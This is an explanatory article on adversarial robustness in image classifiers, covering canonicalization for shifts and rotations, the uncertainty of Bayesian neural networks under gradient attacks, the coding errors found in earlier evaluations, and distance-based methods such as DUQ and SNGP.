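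Blurring before each subsampling step takes less computation, but nonlinear steps can undo the benefit. With blurring, one-pixel shifts still changed the predicted label about 15% of the time for pictures of an unfamiliar size, and up to 20% of the time for atypical photographs.

Shifman and Weiss leave the network unchanged and modify its input. They score every possible crop of an image using only the pixels in that crop, then pass the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the same crop scores highest before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels and must return the same answer. The scoring method doesn't need to locate the object, and even a random filter works.

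A 224-pixel image has 85 possible positions for a 140-pixel crop in each direction. The image and its one-pixel shifts together contain 87 × 87 different crops, and 83 × 83 of these appear in every version. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that it is one of the shared crops is

$$\left(\frac{83}{87}\right)^2 \approx 91\%.$$

This is a lower bound on worst-case consistency, since the network may also give the same label to two different crops. With DINOv2, the best version of the method raised worst-case consistency from 93.45% to 98.78% for one-pixel shifts and from 84.16% to 89.45% for shifts of up to nine pixels. Accuracy fell from 84.11% to 82.43%. The guarantee weakens quickly as the shifts grow, falling to 42% at nine pixels.

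### Turning the image upright first

Canonicalization applies the same idea to other transformations. It converts every input to a standard version before classifying it. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, choose the version that looks most typical according to two large pretrained models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. Write E for a score that is low for typical images and 𝒯 for the set of transformations. The method classifies the image t\*(x), where

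$$t^{*} = \arg\min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} E(t(x)).$$

If the transformations form a group, x and any rotated copy of x have the same set of candidates. The same candidate is selected for both, so the result is invariant even if neither E nor the classifier is. The researchers caution that an invariant answer can still be wrong, since the classifier may misclassify the selected image.

They tested the method on ImageNet photographs rotated by random multiples of 45 degrees, without retraining the classifiers.

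| Classifier | Upright, without | Upright, with | Rotated, without | Rotated, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 64.4% | 49.0% | 62.4% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 72.7% | 58.8% | 71.2% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 73.9% |

The method improves accuracy on rotated images but lowers it on upright ones, because it sometimes rotates them by mistake. It raises overall accuracy only if at least 40% of the inputs are randomly rotated for ResNet-50, or about 22% for CLIP. The method also takes far more computation than ordinary classification, because the large models have to score every candidate.

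With exact invariance, accuracy would be the same on upright and rotated images. The remaining gaps are 1.3 to 2 percentage points, partly because rotation cuts off the corners of the picture. These figures are again averages over random rotations, so they don't give the share of photographs that the method classifies correctly at all eight angles. An attacker could also target the choice of angle, since a small pixel change might be enough to switch it between two orientations with nearly equal scores.

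## Do real networks become uncertain away from their training data?

Besides invariance, the theorem requires a network to have low confidence everywhere outside the small balls around its training images and their label-preserving copies. As with invariance, typical and worst-case inputs give different results. Several kinds of network become less certain on ordinary pictures of an unfamiliar kind, but an attacker can usually find unfamiliar inputs on which the same networks are confident.

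### Confidence far from the data

Kristiadi and colleagues started from a theorem that Hein and colleagues proved in 2019, in which multiplying an input makes a ReLU network ever more confident. To see why, multiply an input x by a growing number t. A unit in the first layer computes t(w·x) + b, where w and b are its weights and bias. This changes sign at most once as t grows, so each unit eventually stays on or stays off. The later layers then settle in the same way, and the score becomes a straight line in t:

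$$s(tx) = at + c.$$

Suppose this holds from t = 1 onwards, with a = 0.5 and c = −1. The logistic function turns the score into a probability of 0.38 at t = 1, 0.98 at t = 10 and 0.9999 at t = 20. The network approaches certainty as t grows unless a is zero.

Pixel values have a maximum, however, so nobody can multiply those in a photograph by ever larger numbers. The proof doesn't establish whether a network is confident about unfamiliar images within the permitted range, so answering that question requires experiments.

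### Digits with a known density

Checking whether uncertainty rises where data are rare requires knowing how common each image is, and nobody knows this for photographs. Gal and Smith therefore made a synthetic version of MNIST. They trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses each digit into two numbers and reconstructs an image from them. They kept the number pairs for the digits 0, 1 and 4, placed a small Gaussian bump on each pair, and added up the bumps to get a probability density. Then they drew 5,000 new pairs from this density and decoded them into training images. The density of any image x is approximately

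$$p(x) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(x \mid z_t),$$

where the z_t are random pairs and p(x | z_t) is the probability that the decoder produces x from z_t.

As an attack on an ordinary network progressed, the density of the images fell, even while they still resembled the originals. On a grid of decoded images, the mutual information of a BNN trained with HMC was high where the density was low, and the correlation was strong.

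This meets the theorem's requirement, but only for images the decoder can produce. Those images form a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space of pixel values, and most of an attacker's possible changes lead off that surface, so a direct attack is a better test. Gal and Smith used the momentum iterative method (MIM), a many-step gradient attack that had won a competition in 2017.

| Network | r | Label changed by noise | Label changed by attack | Average entropy under attack |
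|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.1 | 10% | 14% | 0.47 |
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 3% | 52% | 0.45 |
| HMC | 0.2 | 23% | 32% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 3% | 97% | 0.03 |

At r = 0.2, the ordinary network was almost always wrong and almost always certain. The HMC network became less certain, and the attack did only slightly more damage than noise.

These success rates are lower limits, because a better attack might change more labels. The attack used a single network drawn from the posterior for each gradient step. Feng and colleagues later recommended attacking the average prediction of several networks, but didn't repeat this experiment.

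### Holes in dropout's uncertainty

HMC takes too much computation for large networks, so Gal and Smith also tested dropout, this time on the real MNIST digits. Dropout's mutual information mostly agreed with HMC's, but it fell to zero in some regions far from the data where HMC's didn't. They call these regions "holes".

An attacker can find holes, where the model is confident far from its training data, without gradients. Gal and Smith laid a grid over the two-dimensional latent space, computed the model's uncertainty at each point, and decoded the confident points farthest from any training image. Of these garbage images, 76% got a label with a probability above 0.9, compared with 60% of those made with FGSM. They generated only 15 images, so the difference could be chance.

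Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On MNIST, an ensemble of four lowered MIM's success rate from 37% to 26% at r = 0.1. At r = 0.175, the attack still succeeded 79% of the time, down from 91%. On photographs of cats and dogs, a randomly chosen attacked image had higher uncertainty, measured by mutual information, than a randomly chosen unaltered one 63% of the time with a single network and 77% of the time with an ensemble of five, compared with 50% for guessing.

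An ensemble helps only if its members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, and separately trained networks don't always disagree. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that graph neural networks with different starting weights converged to very similar predictions. They agreed even on shifted data where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the average log loss there by less than 3%.

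Gal and Smith concluded that the main difficulty with practical BNNs was uncertainty that rises too slowly, rather than coverage, and they called for better approximations to the posterior.

### Why the average gradient can vanish

In the infinite-data theorem of Carbone and colleagues, protection comes from gradients that cancel across networks, not from abstention. If a sampled network has zero loss on all valid inputs, its gradient can only be perpendicular to the surface those inputs form. They showed that for each such network there is another that agrees with it on the valid inputs and has the opposite gradient at the point under attack. The two gradients cancel if both networks have the same weight in the posterior.

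The existence of these pairs doesn't guarantee that the posterior weights match. In *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) call the vanishing average a conjecture in the earlier paper, although that paper had presented it as a theorem. They then prove it for infinitely wide BNNs whose valid inputs lie on a flat subspace.

Such a BNN is a Gaussian process, and its average output is a weighted sum of kernel values, one for each training input xᵢ:

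$$m(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x, x_i).$$

Suppose the kernel has the form k(x, x′) = g(x·x′), and let v be a direction at right angles to the subspace. The slope of m in that direction is

$$\sum_i c_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0,$$

because v·xᵢ is zero for every training input. If the data lie on the diagonal of a plane, for example, each xᵢ has the form (a, a) and v is (1, −1), so v·xᵢ = a − a = 0. The proof covers several other kinds of kernel too.

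An experiment on this diagonal agreed with the theory. In one setting, widening an HMC network from 16 to 512 units cut its average sideways slope from 0.056 to 0.013. The slope of an ordinary network fell from 0.43 to 0.12.

A zero slope at the starting point is still a weak guarantee. Suppose the probability of the correct label is 1 − 4δ² after a sideways step of size δ. The slope is zero at δ = 0, but the probability reaches zero at δ = 0.5. An attack that begins with a small random step would reach a point where the slope is not zero and could follow it from there. Bortolussi and colleagues also point out that the sideways slopes of the individual networks need not be zero, and that the cancellation may be only approximate if the data's surface is curved.

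### Attacks that failed because of coding errors

Carbone and colleagues also ran experiments, which don't depend on the theorem. At r = 0.1, an HMC network classified 97.0% of 500 MNIST digits correctly under PGD, but only 85.0% under random changes of the same size. They took this as a sign of vanishing gradients, but the PGD attack may have been broken, since it did less damage than random noise.

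Feng and colleagues examined the code and found that the network's scores were so large that the computer rounded many gradients to zero. If the correct label's score exceeds the others by 100, its probability differs from 1 by less than 10⁻⁴², so the computer stores the probability as exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, and the attack has no direction to follow.

The code also applied softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, to numbers that were already probabilities. With ten labels, this turns a probability of 1 into 0.23 and a probability of 0 into 0.09. The loss then responds much less to a change in the prediction, which weakens the attack.

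Finally, the code averaged the gradients of the networks' separate losses instead of computing the gradient of the loss of their average prediction. Suppose one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.01. The gradient of −log p is −∇p/p, so the second network's ∇p gets 90 times the weight of the first's. The attack therefore mostly targets the network it has already fooled, while the first network keeps the average probability of the correct label at about 0.46.

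With these errors corrected, a 40-step attack reduced the HMC network's accuracy to 2.19%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the appendix gives r = 0.3 for the corrected attack, three times the original radius. Feng and colleagues stress that they dispute the experiments, not the mathematics.

Bortolussi and colleagues more recently reported that, at r = 0.1, an HMC network had 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 33.4% for an ordinary network. They also found that BNNs withstood a gradient-free attack better than ordinary networks did. But their formula for the gradient attacks still averages the gradients of separate networks, so the 86.4% may be too high.

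Smith and Gal's 2018 study of dropout detectors, a separate paper from the one with the theorem, had similar faults. It compared unaltered, noisy and attacked photographs of cats and dogs. The code for the noisy photographs clipped pixel values at 1, although the scale ran to 255. This erased most of each photograph and made the noisy ones nearly identical. The network was very certain about them, which made the detector look better than it was. After Feng and colleagues fixed this and two other errors, the detector did no better than random rejection, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

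They also retested a BNN that Zhang, Hua and colleagues proposed in 2021, which adds a training term for robustness. The original code attacked one randomly chosen network instead of the average, with steps tens of thousands of times larger than the radius. Correcting the attack lowered accuracy under PGD from 11.38% to 4.22% at r = 0.16.

A test can also be too easy without any coding error. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, altered pictures of German traffic signs to fool an ordinary network, then showed the same pictures to several BNNs. Under PGD at r = 0.1, the ordinary network had 2.43% accuracy and the BNNs had 73–79%. But nobody had designed the changes to fool the BNNs. A second ordinary network with different weights might also have resisted some of them, and the study didn't include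 one for comparison.

### Accuracy and detection under working attacks

Feng and colleagues then trained their own BNNs using HMC and three approximate methods: dropout, PSVI and FSVI. The last two are forms of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. PSVI fits a distribution over weights, and FSVI fits one over the functions the network computes.

For the detection tests, they mixed equal numbers of unaltered and attacked digits. The model rejects its most uncertain inputs first, and average selective accuracy is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Suppose it labels all 50 unaltered digits correctly and all 50 attacked ones wrongly. Random rejection then scores 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked digits first, so after 25 rejections it is right on 50 of the remaining 75, or 67%, and after 50 it is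 right on all of them. Its average is about 85%, and a detector that rejects the unaltered digits first averages about 15%. (The paper gives 87.5% and 12.5%, because it treats these curves as straight lines.)

The detection test uses an attack called PGD+, which first changes the label and then uses another 40 steps to lower the uncertainty. A second test mixed digits with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, which the model should reject, and the attacker altered only the clothing. The table gives the results on MNIST at r = 0.3, with average selective accuracies in the last three columns.

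| Method | Accuracy, unaltered digits | Accuracy under PGD | Rejecting attacked digits | Rejecting clothing | Rejecting attacked clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.26% | 0.57% | 60.2% | 83.9% | 47.2% |
| Dropout | 99.39% | 0.52% | 27.3% | 83.9% | 20.0% |
| PSVI | 99.21% | 0.64% | 20.3% | 83.9% | 18.0% |
| FSVI | 99.27% | 0.60% | 17.5% | 84.1% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.34% | 1.10% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

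All the Bayesian methods rejected unaltered images of clothing almost perfectly, so their uncertainty does rise on unfamiliar data. But after small, deliberate changes to the clothing images, the approximate methods rejected real digits before they rejected the clothing. The altered images are close to what Gal and Smith call garbage.

HMC was clearly better than the approximate methods at detection. On MNIST, it scored 60.2% on attacked digits, which was also better than random rejection. But on Fashion-MNIST, at r = 0.1, it scored 41.3%, which was worse than random.

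BNNs were no more accurate under attack than ordinary networks, and they had no marked advantage at smaller radii either. Changes to the digits' true labels can't explain an accuracy below 1%. A change of 0.3 can alter a digit's true label, but in the earlier tests with people, even changes designed to do so succeeded on at most about a quarter of the images.

### Which condition fails?

A network with adversarial examples must fail at least one of the theorem's conditions, so it can't refute the theorem.

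The detection scores are better evidence of this failure than low accuracy, because the theorem allows an attack to change the label if the new prediction isn't confident. The approximate methods were usually more certain about attacked digits than about unaltered ones, so a confidence threshold that accepted most of the unaltered digits would also accept most of the attacked ones.

Missing invariances can't be the cause, because in the theorem they reduce only coverage. These networks label digits almost perfectly, so the uncertainty condition is most likely the one that fails. The gap in the proof for small perturbations is an unlikely explanation, since it would require balls of confident predictions that reach almost from one class of digits to another.

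The evidence against HMC is weaker than that against the approximate methods. Feng and colleagues trained a network with about 100,000 weights on 10,000 digits, discarded 100 samples, and recorded another 100. Each sample took only 20 small steps, so the samples may come from a small part of the posterior, and their predictions may vary less than they should. The network's reported accuracy is also around 96% in the appendix but 99.26% in the results. The experiment shows that the sampled posterior fails the theorem's condition, but the exact posterior might come closer to meeting it.

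Better sampling may not be enough, because the prior matters too. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Blaas and Roberts trained networks with variational inference. Narrow priors gave the networks small Lipschitz constants and made them more robust but kept them from fitting the data, while wide priors let them fit the data at the expense of larger Lipschitz constants and less robustness. Even in linear regression, a much simpler model, the ordinary posterior isn't the most robust choice. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) compared the ordinary posterior with one trained to withstand attacks, using three datasets. On the dataset of abalone ages, the robust posterior lowered the loss under attack from 1.254 to 1.218 but raised the loss without an attack from 1.159 to 1.173.

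### Measuring distance inside the network

Some methods measure distance from the data directly instead of relying on disagreement between networks. DUQ, which van Amersfoort, Smith, Teh and Gal published in 2020, computes a list of features f(x) for each input and stores a typical feature list e_c for each class c. In simplified form, the score of class c is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

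With σ = 1, an input at a feature distance of 0.3 from the typical cat has a "cat" score of 0.96, and one at a distance of 3 has a score of 0.01. If every score is low, the model abstains. SNGP, another method of this kind, replaces a network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so its variance grows with distance from the training features.

Both methods fail under feature collapse, when the network gives an unfamiliar input the same features as a familiar one. If a network distinguishes cats from dogs only by the shape of their ears, a fox with pointed ears has the same features as a typical cat. Its feature distance from the typical cat is zero, so the model classifies it as a cat with certainty. Feature collapse is a form of the excessive invariance that Jacobsen and colleagues blamed on the usual training loss.

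To prevent it, DUQ penalises features that change too little or too much with the input. SNGP uses layers of the form h(x) = x + g(x) and limits the Lipschitz constant of g. If that constant is α < 1, the triangle inequality gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

Two different inputs therefore never get identical features, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With α = 0.5, ten layers can shrink one distance by a factor of about a thousand (0.5¹⁰) and stretch another by a factor of 58. The features of an unfamiliar picture could still end up very close to those of familiar ones.

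The lower limit also conflicts with the theorem's first condition. A shift-invariant network must give a photograph and its shifted copy the same output, but under the lower limit their features must differ. To meet both conditions, a network has to map all inputs in an orbit to the same features while keeping different orbits apart. The rotation-invariant kernel for the two spheres does this, but for photographs someone would first have to specify the orbits.

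Distance-based methods haven't withstood attacks so far. Feng and colleagues cite 2018 work by Grosse and colleagues that attacked both the labels and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, and 2022 work by Zeng and colleagues that defeated methods using radial basis functions and Gaussian processes to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### Newer attacks and defences

Uncertainty is a function of the input, so an attacker can follow its gradient as easily as the gradient of the loss. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) use this in a general method in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*. The attacker chooses a target distribution over the labels, such as 99% "dog", and looks for the permitted input x′ whose predicted distribution has the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A uniform target would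 instead make the model abstain on a valid image. The method needs only samples from the posterior, so it works even when the exact posterior is unavailable.

The same team proposes defences in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025). One of them assumes that an attack changes the input but not the true label, which is the assumption that certificates make about the task. The model receives an altered input x′ and considers which original might have produced it. If the training images xᵢ serve as the possible originals, the prediction of a single network becomes

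$$p(y \mid x') \approx \sum_i w_i\, p(y \mid x_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{p(x' \mid x_i)}{\sum_k p(x' \mid x_k)},$$

where p(x′ | xᵢ) is the probability that an attack on xᵢ produces x′.

This resembles a nearest-neighbour rule without a cut-off, because the weights add up to 1 however far x′ is from the data. Suppose the model of the attack is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a picture of random static is 20 units from the only training cat and 21 from the only training dog. The cat's weight is then e^20.5 (about 800 million) times the dog's. If the network labels the cat confidently, the defence labels the static "cat" with the same confidence.

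Arce and colleagues note more practical problems with the method, which requires storing the whole training set and knowing the probability of each possible attack. They therefore also propose training the network on a distribution of attacks, which generalises adversarial training.
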